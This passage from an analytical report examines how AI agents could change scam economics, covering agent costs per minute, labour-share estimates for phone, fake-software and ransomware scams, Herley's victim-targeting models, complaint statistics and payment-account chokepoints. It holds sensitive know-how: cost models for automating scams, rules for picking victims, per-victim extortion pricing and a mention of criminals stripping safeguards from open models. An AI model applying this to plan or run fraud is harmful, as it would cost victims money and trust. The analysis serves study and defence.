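The ratio also doesn't show that AI caused the difference. Large operations have more money for tools and more reason to buy them, so they would appear in the left-hand column more often even if the tools did nothing. This would exaggerate any benefit from AI. The right-hand column, meanwhile, includes anyone who used a free chatbot or paid for one by card, which could hide a real benefit. That could describe every insider in the interviews who used ChatGPT. A better test would follow operations from before their first payment to an AI vendor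 until some months after it, and compare them with others that had started at the same size.

The transfer data can't confirm The Next Web's interpretation that the same operation is reaching more people and getting more of them to pay, because the number of people reached is missing. If the transfers are payments from victims and both groups were active for equally long, operations that bought AI tools received nine times as many transfers, each half as large. That would fit a shift towards more victims who each lose less, which cheaper labour should encourage. It would also fit large operations running a different mix of scams.

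Estimates of AI's role in scams depend heavily on the definition of an AI scam. Chainalysis also found that 60% of the money victims sent to known scam wallets went to scammers who used AI, up from just over 20% in 2024, according to Jakobson's *AI-Enabled Crypto Scams Explode 200% in a Year*. In the FBI's data for 2025, complaints that mention AI account for only 5.8% of cryptocurrency losses. Chainalysis counts all money sent to a scammer who uses AI for anything, while the FBI counts only cases in which someone mentioned it. The share of losses that would not have happened without AI could be below both figures.

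### From conversation to payment

Of the terms in the profit equation, the tests provide the most evidence on handling cost, h. An agent can write a personal email for a few cents, hold a phone conversation for well under a dollar, and keep up a friendly chat for a week. The tests provide less evidence on q, the share of people reached who respond. In the largest email test, personalisation raised clicks by a factor of 1.8, but a scammer needs further responses after the click.

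These studies don't estimate s, the share of respondents who pay. The closest substitute is the finding that 10 of 22 people installed an app for an agent they had been texting for a week. Reports from real operations can't supply the estimate because people there still supervise the conversations and collect the money.

Low-end scams may be automated soon even though romance scams have not been fully automated. Romance scammers have less reason to automate, because their workers are unusually cheap and one bad conversation can lose them a great deal. Tech-support scammers pay wages, follow a short script and can tolerate losing most callers. By the end of 2024, agents had separately performed most parts of a tech-support scam call, except persuading a real person to pay.

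## How far would AI agents cut costs and raise volume?

The amount that agents could save a scammer depends on how much of the total cost is labour. If labour makes up a share L of total cost, and agents remove a fraction x of the labour cost after the scammer has paid for the agents, then

**fall in total cost = L · x**

If wages are 20% of costs and an agent does the work for a quarter of the wage, total cost falls by 0.20 × 0.75, or 15%. Even free labour would cut it by only 20%, because advertising, commissions, card fees and laundering would cost the same as before.

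### A forecast of 90%

Wesselink, Narendra and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams. Are Banks Ready?*, expect a far larger fall. They work for the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises banks, and estimate that the cost of running scams and fraud could drop by 90% or more once agents can run them from start to finish without people. Successful scams and fraud could then at least double, they estimate.

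The forecast depends on agents' abilities continuing to improve tenfold a year, as they have since 2024 by BCG's measure. At that rate, within one to two years of June 2026, models would be able to run scams that last days or weeks. The forecast is also based on the assumptions that models anyone can download typically catch up with the leading ones in six to 12 months, and that criminals can strip out their safeguards. The main illustration is a crime syndicate that runs romance scams with thousands of agents on smuggled hardware. The forecast also covers invoice fraud, stolen accounts and business email compromise, but it doesn't include a breakdown of costs.

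Without such a breakdown, a 90% cut can still be checked against labour's share of costs. Labour savings alone can cut costs by 90% only if labour makes up at least 90% of them, and at exactly 90% the agents would have to be free. If agents cost a tenth as much as the workers they replace, labour would have to be the only cost. Romance baiting comes closest to this, but the many workers agents might replace there are also the cheapest.

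The forecast's 90% fall in costs and its doubling of successes are also only loosely connected. If costs fell by 90%, the same money would pay for ten times as many attempts, so if successes only doubled, each attempt would succeed a fifth as often. Wesselink and colleagues therefore expect either steeply diminishing returns or much lower spending by criminals. Successes could also double without costs falling by anything like 90%.

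### What an agent costs in late 2026

AI companies charge for text by the token, a word or piece of a word. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists prices from $0.75 per million tokens read and $3.75 per million written for Gemini 3.8 Flash to $4 and $20 for Gemini 4 Carbon. The Flash price is introductory and doubles in January 2027. Suppose an agent reads 90,000 tokens in one customer-support chat, mostly by rereading the conversation before each reply, and writes 3,000. The chat would cost between 8 and 42 cents, depending on the model. A worker paid $3 an hour who spent 15 minutes on the same chat would cost $1.50, if chats filled half of the worker's paid time.

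Voice costs more. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, a model that can listen and speak at the same time, costs 5 cents a minute. It works over the phone and hands harder reasoning to a second model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The customer pays for the second model separately. OpenAI also charges for silence, such as when a caller is looking for a bank card. If the second model reads 240,000 tokens and writes 6,000 during a 22-minute call, it adds 1 to 5 cents a minute at Google's prices. Rereading can be much cheaper, since Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists 20 cents per million tokens, instead of $4, for text that Gemini 4 Carbon has recently processed.

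An agent therefore costs about 6 to 10 cents a minute before telephone charges. *OpenAI Realtime API pricing*, a guide by the software developer Fora Soft, gives a similar estimate of 6 to 11 cents for an alternative OpenAI voice model, and 2 to 5 cents for its smaller version. VoxRater, a review site, gives 7 to 48 cents including the phone line. For the larger model, VoxRater's lowest figure is one cent above Fora Soft's, which suggests that the cheapest telephone charge is roughly a cent a minute.

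The Indian call-centre worker assumed earlier earns $3 an hour and is on the phone half the time, so each minute of conversation costs 10 cents. At list prices, an AI agent costs 60% to 100% as much as that worker, and 12% to 20% as much as someone on $15 an hour. Voice agents have improved greatly since Fang and colleagues paid 6 to 15 cents a minute in 2024, but prices have changed little.

### Three estimates

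The tables below count every cost, including commissions, refunds and payment fees. A dagger (†) marks an assumed number. Each table runs from assumptions that make the saving small to assumptions that make it large.

The first estimate is for fake software sold through affiliates. It starts from the fake antivirus income statement.

| Per $100 of sales | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | $55 | $55 | $30 |
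| Processor, refunds and chargebacks (including $2† for chargebacks) | $23 | $23 | $20 |
| Servers and domains | $1† | $1† | $1† |
| Labour | $2† | $8† | $25† |
| Total cost | $81 | $87 | $76 |
| Labour share, L | 2% | 9% | 33% |
| Labour cost removed, x | 50%† | 80%† | 95%† |
| **Fall in total cost** | **1%** | **7%** | **31%** |

This result depends most on the wage bill, which is unknown. If labour costs $20 instead of $8 in the middle case, the saving more than doubles, to 16%. Cutting the affiliates' commission to $30 raises the saving only to 10%.

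The second estimate is for a phone scam that sells a $291 repair. It keeps the call lengths, $3 hourly wage, idle time and payment costs from the earlier wage estimate.

| Per sale | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls needed | 5† | 10† | 50† |
| Price of each incoming call | $30† | $10† | $1† |
| Cost of calls | $150 | $100 | $50 |
| Wages | $15† | $26† | $114† |
| Payment costs | $67† | $67† | $67† |
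| Telephone, at 1 cent a minute† | $2 | $3 | $11 |
| Total cost | $234 | $196 | $242 |
| Labour share, L | 6% | 13% | 47% |
| Agent's price per minute, without telephone | 10 cents | 6 cents | 2 cents |
| Labour cost removed, x | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| **Fall in total cost** | **0%** | **5%** | **38%** |

The hourly wage matters most here. If the middle case had a $15 wage, agents would cut total cost by 38% instead of 5%. With human staff, that call centre would lose about $9 on every sale, so agents could make the scam profitable in countries where wages now rule it out. Idle time has the next largest effect. If workers were on the phone for only a quarter of their paid hours, the saving would be 16%. Lowering the agent's price from 10 cents to 2 cents raises the saving from zero to 11%.

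Refunds and card fees are arguably not costs of running a scam. Leaving them out raises the middle estimate of the saving to 8% and the high estimate to 52%.

For mass ransomware, the only measured number is the average ransom, about $810. The estimate treats the operator and affiliates as one business, so the commission between them cancels out.

| Per ransom of $810 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
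| Getting the program onto computers | $200† | $100† | $40† |
| Laundering | $162† | $81† | $41† |
| Servers | $5† | $5† | $5† |
| Programming and support | $10† | $40† | $100† |
| Total cost | $377 | $226 | $186 |
| Labour share, L | 3% | 18% | 54% |
| Labour cost removed, x | 30%† | 60%† | 90%† |
| **Fall in total cost** | **1%** | **11%** | **48%** |

The saving depends most on the cost of programming and support per ransom. Raising that cost from $10 to $100 in the middle case raises the saving from 3% to 21%. Most of the cost is fixed, so the amount per ransom falls as the number of victims grows. A program as widespread as STOP needs very little labour per victim, while a beginner with a dozen victims needs a lot. AI would therefore save beginners the largest share of their costs.

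It would do less for the emails that spread such programs. Locky had fewer than one payer per million emails, so each email brought in less than 0.08 cents on average. If a short message takes 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, generating it with Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost about 0.19 cents. Individually written emails would therefore need at least 2.3 payers per million to cover the cost of the text.

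All three estimates count only the labour the scammer pays for directly. An affiliate's commission also pays for the affiliate's own work, some of which an agent could do. Suppose that a third of the commission in the middle fake-software case pays for labour, that agents cut that labour cost by 80% and that affiliates pass on the whole saving. Total cost would then fall by 24% instead of 7%. But affiliates who can find buyers have little reason to accept a lower commission if buyers are still hard to find.

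### From cheaper attempts to more victims

A lower cost per attempt doesn't by itself create more victims. In the middle phone case, the scammer could keep the savings, about $10 per sale, or spend them on more attempts, which would increase the number of victims by 6%. In the high cases, the same spending would buy 45% more fake-software sales, 60% more phone sales and 94% more ransoms, if extra traffic cost no more than existing traffic. The ransom figure is close to BCG's doubling, although costs have fallen by only half.

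Increasing the share of callers who pay would reduce cost per sale much more than replacing staff. If one caller in five bought the repair instead of one in ten, cost per sale would fall by 32% with human staff still answering the phones, six times the saving from replacing them in the middle case. The same number of calls would also produce twice as many victims.

New criminals are the remaining source of growth. Cheap tools can attract them even when most will earn nothing, as LockBit's $777 panel showed. How much growth they add depends on whether they find new victims or compete for the same ones.

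### What stays scarce

With AI agents, the main limit on scammers would be how many calls they could attract, not how many people they had to answer them. OpenAI lets its largest ordinary customers run 500 GPT-Live conversations at once. Running around the clock, that many agents could handle nearly 33,000 calls a day at 22 minutes each, compared with about 100 for a call centre with 11 staff. The 142 scam domains that Miramirkhani and colleagues monitored together had about 28,000 visitors a day. Even if every visitor had phoned, some of the agents would have been idle. At $10 a call, enough calls to keep them all busy would cost about $327,000 a day.

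Phone numbers, which scammers replaced much more slowly than web pages, would also run short. A number that receives many more calls is likely to attract complaints sooner. Accounts that can receive the money are even scarcer. Several dozen small payment processors were responsible for most of the fake antivirus trade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Follow the Money*. Doubling sales would roughly double disputes, so a scammer would reach the processor's limit sooner. Scammers who avoid cards would need more mule accounts or more laundering instead.

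Victims' attention and savings may be the hardest to expand. A person who hears from ten fake repair companies in a month probably won't buy ten repairs and may stop answering unknown numbers.

### Phishing and the overfished sea

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) uses that last shortage to argue that easier fraud makes criminals poorer. It compares phishing to fishing in open waters. Nobody owns the fish, so boats keep arriving until the catch per boat barely pays for the trip. By then, overfishing may also have shrunk the total catch. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons.

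In their model, the shared resource is X, the pool of money that phishers could steal:

**growth of the pool = f(X) − m·H**

Here f(X) is how fast the pool refills and H is how much phishers take. The multiplier m is at least 1, because someone who has lost a dollar tends to guard the rest more carefully. Takings are sustainable only when the pool stays the same size, which means H = f(X)/m.

More phishing leaves a smaller pool of money to steal. Total takings are zero if nobody phishes or if everyone is phished so often that nothing is left, so they must peak in between. A single owner of the pool would not phish beyond that peak. Independent phishers continue until an hour of phishing earns only what it costs them, including the wage they give up elsewhere. In Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley says that phishing pays like other low-skill work.

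A hypothetical example shows how automation affects a scam. Suppose criminals spend E million hours a year on the scam, and each hour brings in $20 × (1 − E/100). More criminals join until an hour brings in only as much as it costs.

| Cost of an hour's work | Hours worked (million) | Total takings ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | 20 | 320 |
| $12 | 40 | 480 |
| $8 | 60 | 480 |
| $4 | 80 | 320 |
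| $2 | 90 | 180 |

If automation halves the cost from $8 to $4, criminals work a third more, but their total takings fall by a third. The first to automate make a good profit until others copy them. Herley and Florêncio point to English privateers of the 1620s, whose excess profits lasted about four years. But if the cost starts at $16 and falls to $8, total takings rise by half. Whether lower costs raise or reduce total takings depends on which side of their peak the scam is on.

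Herley and Florêncio argue that phishing has passed the level of effort at which its total revenue peaks. Effort could settle below that level only if that much effort cost more than it brought in, or if something kept newcomers out. Neither seemed likely, because phishing needed little skill and, according to a survey they cite, had already reached 66% of people by email.

In scams that depend on conversation, talking to one caller still costs about $2, whereas sending an email cost almost nothing in 2008. Many people have seen a fake virus warning, but far fewer have spent 20 minutes talking to a patient and persuasive scammer. Such scams may therefore still be before the peak, where cheaper labour increases the total.

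Barriers to entry also seem to have protected some earlier criminals from competition. Two of the fake antivirus businesses took in money at a rate of more than $45 million a year, which is hard to explain if anyone could enter the market and compete the profits away. The need for a willing payment processor may have kept competitors out. If AI makes everything else easy but access to processors stays scarce, the people who control that access stand to gain most.

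The data behind the theory are weaker than its logic. Herley and Florêncio estimated American phishing losses at $61 million a year. They assumed that 0.37% of 165 million internet users typed a password into a phishing site, that criminals got into half of those accounts and that each victim lost $200. The $200 was the median loss in a survey whose mean was $886. They distrusted the mean because a few exaggerated answers can inflate it, but some large losses are real, and using the mean would raise the total to about $270 million. Dividing $61 million among the 113,000 user names other researchers had counted in an underground market gives about $540 each. But one person can have several names, and many of those users may never have phished anyone.

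Low earnings might not reduce the number of scammers. Herley and Florêncio suggest that stories of easy money keep attracting beginners, who replace those who give up. They also suggest that experienced phishers may earn more by selling services to beginners than by phishing. Sellers of AI scam kits could likewise profit even if their buyers never do.

People can suffer more even while criminals earn less. When the cost of work in the example falls from $8 to $4, takings drop by a third, but the hours criminals spend bothering people rise by a third. Most of those people lose no money, but they lose time and may stop trusting genuine messages from their bank. Herley and Florêncio considered this loss of trust more serious than the stolen money. The pool can also grow, for example when translation lets scammers reach people whose language they don't speak.

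### How agents could break these limits

The labour limit applies if agents only replace workers. If they also persuaded more people, the savings would extend to every cost of finding and handling victims. On the very generous assumption that the agent's 2.5-fold lead over beginners in the week-long chat trial applied to payments, one caller in four would buy the repair instead of one in ten. With an agent at 6 cents a minute, the cost per sale would fall by 41%, and the same number of calls would produce 2.5 times as many victims, which exceeds BCG's doubling.

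Full automation could go further by replacing labour throughout the supply chain. Agents might build the web pages, place the advertisements, write the malware, open accounts and recruit mules. Wesselink and colleagues also imagine agents that share successful tactics and vary their transfer requests to learn which ones banks block. If that worked, scammers would keep a larger share of each payment, whereas the estimates above hold that share fixed. One person could also run scams now too small to justify hiring anyone.

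Even this wouldn't easily cut the cost of a phone scam by 90% if victims pay by card. In the middle case, the total cost per sale would have to fall from $196 to below $20, and refunds and chargebacks alone come to about $23. A scammer who took gift cards or cryptocurrency would avoid refunds and chargebacks but would have to pay to turn the proceeds into cash.

Competition would also reverse some of the savings. If one caller in four paid, a scammer could afford about $54 for each incoming call, up from about $20, and rival scammers would bid the price up towards that level. The cost per victim could then return to its earlier level or go higher, with most of the gain going to whoever sold the calls, but there would still be 2.5 times as many victims.

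## Whom would scammers target if conversation cost almost nothing?

Scammers ignore most of the people who might pay them, because finding them would mean talking to too many others who never will. Cheaper conversation therefore changes which people are worth talking to, as well as raising the profit on each existing victim.

### Why an absurd email can be good business

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, tried to explain why emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune so often place the money in Nigeria, when many people associate the country with this fraud. On a website that collects such emails, 51% placed the money in Nigeria and another 34% placed it elsewhere in West Africa. Scammers could easily name another country, since they already invent the corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes in their stories.

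Herley argues that scammers send absurd emails because replies take work to handle. Sending the email costs almost nothing per recipient, but somebody has to carry on a long correspondence by hand with each person who replies. A plausible email would attract more viable victims, but also many people who write back for a while and then realise it is a scam. An absurd email puts off nearly everyone except the most credulous, so the few who reply are unusually likely to pay.

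The invented figures below compare two such emails, each sent to the same number of people. Every victim is worth $1,000.

| | Absurd email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 5,000 |
| People who pay | 20 | 40 |
| Profit if each false positive costs $20 | $18,400 | −$59,200 |
| Profit if each false positive costs $0.20 | $19,984 | $39,008 |

The plausible email becomes the better choice once a false positive costs less than about $4.10.

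Schneier and Raghavan predicted this reversal in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT appeared. They argue that scammers have always had enough replies but lacked the labour to turn them into payments. With a language model doing that work, a scammer can use a subtler story, which far more people would believe. They add that a model's tendency to confidently make things up, a fault in most jobs, helps in a scam because the model always has an answer. An agent could also filter out sceptical people, as the absurd email does, by dropping them after a few messages.

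Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley counted the emails scammers sent but had no data on which ones made money. Beginners may copy a familiar format because it takes little effort, while a smaller number of plausible emails earn more. If so, Herley's arithmetic of false positives would still hold, but the Nigerian emails would be poor evidence that scammers follow it.

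### Who becomes worth pursuing

Herley's model turns this reasoning into a rule. Let d be the share of people who are viable victims, G the net gain from each one, and C the cost of a false positive. The scammer can see some signs about each person, such as their age, address or reply to a message. Pursuing that person is worthwhile if

**P(viable | signs) · G > P(not viable | signs) · C**

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that someone is viable are d/(1 − d) multiplied by how much more common their signs are among viable victims than among other people. Rearranging gives

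**P(signs | viable) / P(signs | not viable) > (1 − d)/d × C/G**

Suppose one person in 1,000 is viable, each viable victim is worth $1,000, and a false positive costs $20. The right-hand side is then 999 × 0.02, or about 20, so the scammer should pursue only people whose signs are at least 20 times as common among viable victims as among everyone else. If C falls to $0.20, the threshold falls to about 0.2. A conversation is then worthwhile even with someone whose signs are four times as common among everyone else as among viable victims.

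The scammer used to need a 1 in 51 chance of payment to break even and now needs only 1 in 5,001. Pursuing the average person, who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying, used to lose the scammer an expected $19 and now gains an expected 80 cents. Ordinary people therefore become worth pursuing, including those who show no sign of being gullible, who reply with doubts, or who have already said no once.

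The number of extra victims depends on how well the signs separate viable people from non-viable ones. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer who compares one random person from each group can tell which is viable 90% of the time. The table applies that example to a million people, 1,000 of them viable.

| Cost of a false positive | $20 | $4 | $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 228 | 556 | 964 |
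| False positives | 5,200 | 47,000 | 492,000 |
| Profit | $123,000 | $367,000 | $865,000 |

With the hundredfold fall in cost, scammers defraud roughly four times as many people, but the number they bother without defrauding rises 94-fold. The middle column is closer to what agents can do at late-2026 prices. At those prices, using an agent instead of a worker paid $3 an hour cuts the cost of a text chat by a factor of roughly 4 to 19, and the cost of a phone call by much less.

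The price of finding people also limits the effect. If a scammer pays $10 for each incoming call, each false positive still costs $10 even when conversation is free, so the threshold can't fall below about 10. Once a call comes in, the scammer has already spent the $10, and only the cost of talking matters in deciding whether to continue. Agents should therefore have more effect on how long scammers persist with people who have already responded than on whom scammers pay to reach.

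Cheaper attempts would also make beginners less likely to go broke before finding a victim. Herley describes a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Even if the scam would be profitable in the long run, the scammer has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 20 cents an attempt, the same $10,000 would pay for 50,000 attempts and bring in about 50 victims.

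Small groups of potential victims would lose some protection too. In another of Herley's examples, the most profitable strategy reaches 34% of viable victims if one scam works on all of them. If they fall into 20 groups that each need a different scam, the share drops to 2%, because viable victims for any one scam are rarer. If each false positive cost a hundredth as much, the scammer would reach about 68% of them, even with the 20 groups.

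### Do agents end the choice between mass and tailored attacks?

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley defines a scalable attack as one whose cost rises very little when the number of people attacked doubles, and a targeted attack as one whose cost also doubles. The Nigerian scam starts as a scalable attack and becomes a targeted one when somebody replies.

By this definition, an AI agent's conversations are still targeted, because their total cost grows in proportion to their number. A million conversations at 20 cents each cost $200,000. But attackers care whether the cost per person is less than the expected gain per person. In the worked example, that gain is $1, so an attacker would lose an average of $19 on each $20 conversation but make 80 cents on each 20-cent one.

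The same applies to research on victims. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of bank accounts that can be accessed with the name of the user's dog. Knowing the name might let a criminal into an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. In the 2024 phishing test, an agent researched and wrote to each person for about four cents. At that price, targeting a million people would cost $40,000, which the criminal could recover from 40 accounts worth $1,000 each. Agents therefore make tailored attacks affordable against people with ordinary amounts of money to steal. These attacks still cost more than spam, so the lowest-yield scams will probably keep sending everyone the same message.

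### What complaint data show so far

If cheap conversation is changing who loses money to scams, complaints should show a shift in victims over time. Differences between groups at a single point in time are not enough, because scammers chose among people long before language models. *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020) cites two small experiments in which spam varied with the recipient's age, income and nationality.

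If conversation cost almost nothing, scammers could profit from smaller sums and poorer victims. Suppose one in 20 targets pays. A scammer who spends $20 on each of the 19 who don't must take at least $380 from the one who does to recover that money. If the scammer spends only 20 cents on each, $3.80 is enough. More people should therefore lose money, and the typical loss should fall.

Some figures are consistent with this. Of the people who reported fraud to the FTC, 27% had lost money in 2023 and 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed about the same. Among people in their twenties, the median loss was about $417 in 2024, according to AARP, and $305 in 2025, according to *Americans Under 30 Lost Nearly $500M to Scams in 2025* (2026).

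Other figures point the opposite way. Reports to the FTC rose from 2.6 million to about 3 million in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026). Losses rose faster, so the average loss per report went from about $4,800 to $5,300. The Spokesman-Review reports that the FTC attributes part of the increase to many more losses of $100,000 or more. Among just 1,376 complaints to the National Consumers League, the median phishing loss doubled to $2,060, according to *It’s Fraud Friday!*.

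Small and large losses could both be growing. But the lower median among people in their twenties may have nothing to do with AI. Fletcher (2025), in *FTC Data Insights*, shows that adults under 60 are much more likely than older people to report losses from online shopping scams. A few more bad purchases could pull the median down. None of these figures includes victims' incomes, so we can't tell from them whether scammers are reaching poorer people.

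Many older people have savings, so they were already worth pursuing when conversation was expensive. If conversation becomes cheap, the new victims should come mainly from groups that scammers used to skip. Herley's rule therefore doesn't predict a shift towards older people.

The FBI's figures for people aged 60 and over seem to contradict this. Their reported losses rose by 59% in 2025, to $7.7 billion, and that rise made up about two thirds of the increase across all ages. But the pattern differs by type of crime, as the table of this age group's share of complaints shows.

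| Share of complaints from people aged 60 and over | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and customer support | 47% | 47% | 45% |
| Government impersonation | 25% | 26% | 27% |
| Investment | 16% | 20% | 23% |
| Extortion | 11% | 15% | 10% |

Older people's share rose clearly only in investment fraud. In tech-support fraud, their losses grew by 6% in 2025, while everyone else's more than doubled, from $482 million to $1.09 billion. This is consistent with a wider range of victims, but not with a move to small sums, because the average loss outside the older group rose from about $25,000 to $41,000. About a fifth of all complaints don't include an age, so small changes in these shares are unreliable.

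Older people also mention AI less often, in 1.6% of their complaints compared with 2.4% of other complaints. They may encounter it less or be less likely to suspect it.

Herley notes that someone who has fallen for one scam may be more likely to fall for a "recovery" scam, in which a supposed lawyer or official offers to get the lost money back for a fee. People with large past losses were already attractive targets when conversation was expensive, and cheap conversation would add people who had lost only $50. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency in 2025. The reported losses of $1.4 billion can include money lost to the original scam, so they are a poor measure of how much victims lost to the second one. The FBI's report mentions more impersonation of officials and recovery firms but gives no earlier total for comparison.

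Schneier and Raghavan expect one scammer to work in every language at once, and workers in scam compounds have described using translation to enter new markets. Complaint data can't yet confirm a wider shift because the FBI breaks its figures down by age, state and crime but not by language. In 2025 the bureau warned about criminals who posed as health insurers and Chinese police to defraud Chinese speakers in the United States, but criminals who speak Chinese could run that scam without AI.

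Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish, had 129 complaints per 100,000 people in 2025, fewer than any state, and the lowest losses per person. A language barrier might explain part of that, as might lower incomes or less reporting to a federal agency. If Puerto Rico's losses began to catch up with the states' while reporting habits stayed the same, that would be some evidence that the language barrier was weakening.

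Complaints are a weak test of all these predictions because people rarely report small losses. An annual survey like Gallup's, with questions about income and the language of the scam, would be a much better test.

### Are home users worth extorting again?

Agents could also choose a different threat for each victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that criminals have had to choose between doing the same thing to millions of people and working hard on one valuable target. Home ransomware takes the first approach and locks everyone's files, although many people have backups or keep their files online. A language model could instead search each computer for whatever its owner would pay most to protect.

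The researchers tested this on half a million old emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. A language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its finds were correct. A standard search tool found about half as many, and just under 70% of its finds were correct. The search tool cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails, the number of passwords the model found varied by only 6% between languages, while the search tool found less than a tenth as many in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin as in English.

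Claude 3.5 Sonnet also worked out, without human help, that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. Reading everyone's email this way would have cost several thousand dollars, which is $20 per employee if the total was $3,000. On the assumptions used earlier, an affiliate could expect only about $32 from each infected home computer, so this cost would have taken up most of the income.

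Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some of these attacks were too expensive to use widely in 2025, but they expect falling prices to change that. GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price. A similar price drop would cut the cost of reading one person's email from $20 to 20 cents.

Even free reading might not add much, because a secret is valuable to a scammer only if its owner would pay to hide it. If one computer in 150 held such a secret and a third of the owners paid $3,000, the scammer would make about $7 per infected computer, a fifth of the $32. Such secrets could be much more common among home users, since the Enron emails came from work accounts two decades ago. A model that read 540 photos from one researcher's phone found medical information and relatives' dates of birth.

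Scammers may gain more from setting a separate price for each person than from finding secrets. Suppose that among the owners of 100 infected computers, two would pay at most $2,000, five at most $800 and twenty at most $150. The best single price is $800, which would bring in $5,600 from seven people. An agent that could judge each owner's limit would collect $11,000 from 27 people. Twenty of them would be new victims paying small sums, the group whose exposure to scams should increase most when conversation costs almost nothing.

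*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) concludes that automation will make smaller, previously unprofitable victims worth extorting. Running its prototype on a commercial model cost about 70 cents per attack. But criminals would still have to pay to infect computers and launder ransoms. Even if the ransom were set separately for each victim, an affiliate with an 80% share would keep only $88 per infected home computer in the example above, a tiny fraction of what an attacked company brings in. Tailored extortion would therefore mainly suit criminals who can't break into companies, and it could make the remaining ransomware aimed at home users more harmful.

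Threats to reveal secrets already work on people with little money. In 2025, the FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images. People in their twenties made the most reports and lost an average of $330, while those aged 60 and over lost an average of about $2,400. These averages include people who paid nothing. There is no sign yet of a boom driven by AI, as complaints about extortion of all kinds rose by only 3% that year and losses fell by 14%.

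### Suspicion and scarce accounts

Herley's rule assumes a fixed share of viable victims, but people who hear from scammers constantly may become harder to fool. In the million-person example, that share would have to fall by almost three quarters to bring the number of victims back to 228. That is a large fall, but scammers would be approaching half the population instead of about one person in 200.

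Reducing the number of viable victims also protects the public less when conversation costs less. Herley shows that if viable victims are already very rare, making them ten times rarer can cut the number a scammer finds by a factor of about 1,000, because the scammer has to become so selective that almost nobody is worth pursuing. If pursuing someone who won't pay cost a hundredth as much, the same change would cut the number by a factor of only about 70. Bots that pose as victims to waste scammers' time would also be less effective if conversation cost less.

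Collecting payment is a harder limit on whom scammers can target. Herley counts a person as viable only if the scammer can extract the money and keep it. According to Herley, a money mule can make one or two transfers before banks start reversing them. Four times as many victims would therefore require about four times as many mules. If each usable transfer costs $100 to arrange, nobody with less than $100 to lose is worth pursuing, however cheap the conversation.

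A shortage of accounts could even push scammers towards richer people. A scammer who can collect only 200 payments can't take small sums from 964 victims, but could use agents to search a far larger population for the 200 with the most savings. Cheap conversation would then raise the average loss per victim instead of lowering it, which would fit the FTC's growing number of six-figure cases.

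## Would cutting off payments still work?

Scammers still need accounts that can receive money, however cheap conversation becomes. Around 2011, brand owners and card networks made such accounts scarcer by shutting down those used by online counterfeit sellers. Fake antivirus sellers lost access to card payments at about the same time, and their trade shrank within weeks. Repeating this would be harder now, mainly because most of the money victims report losing no longer passes through card networks.

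### Why payment was the weak point

The evidence for targeting payments came from *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011), a study of the businesses behind spam for medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software. From August to October 2010, the researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam. They identified the affiliate programme behind each shop, then bought goods to see where the money went.

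To accept cards, a shop needs an account at an acquiring bank, which collects the money from customers' banks and is liable if the shop disappears. The researchers obtained bank details for 76 purchases, and only 13 acquiring banks had handled them. Three of these banks served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam. The table compares card accounts with the other things a spammer needs.

| Resource | Largest supplier's share | Replacement |
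|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40% | Under $1 in bulk, within minutes |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% | From about $30 a month, on demand |
| Card account | Over 60% | Days or weeks, with a new bank to persuade |

Domain names were also fairly concentrated, but a spammer could choose from about 900 registrars. Few banks would knowingly accept such risky merchants.

The 95% is a share of spam, not of sales, so a programme that sent a lot of spam but sold little counts heavily. The researchers also assumed that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which their purchases largely supported. Their follow-up orders are better evidence that banks were scarce. Over the next four months, many programmes changed banks, but only one bank appeared that the researchers had not already seen.

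Losing an account was also expensive. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that banks often held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover disputes, and could keep the money if the merchant broke the rules. On those terms, the fake antivirus business AV1, which took in $11.3 million in about three months, would have had up to $1.1 million at risk.

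### What happened when banks closed the accounts

*Priceless* tested the idea on 25 programmes that sold medicines and 15 that sold pirated software. Over two years, the researchers attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded. Meanwhile, brand owners began making their own test purchases and complaining to Visa. Visa passed the complaints to the acquiring bank and could fine it. The researchers obtained the dates of about 170 complaints.

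The account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint in all but a few cases. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, compares what sellers did after losing an account when there had been a complaint and when there had not.

| After an account went out of use | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |
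| Next sale through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Next sale through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

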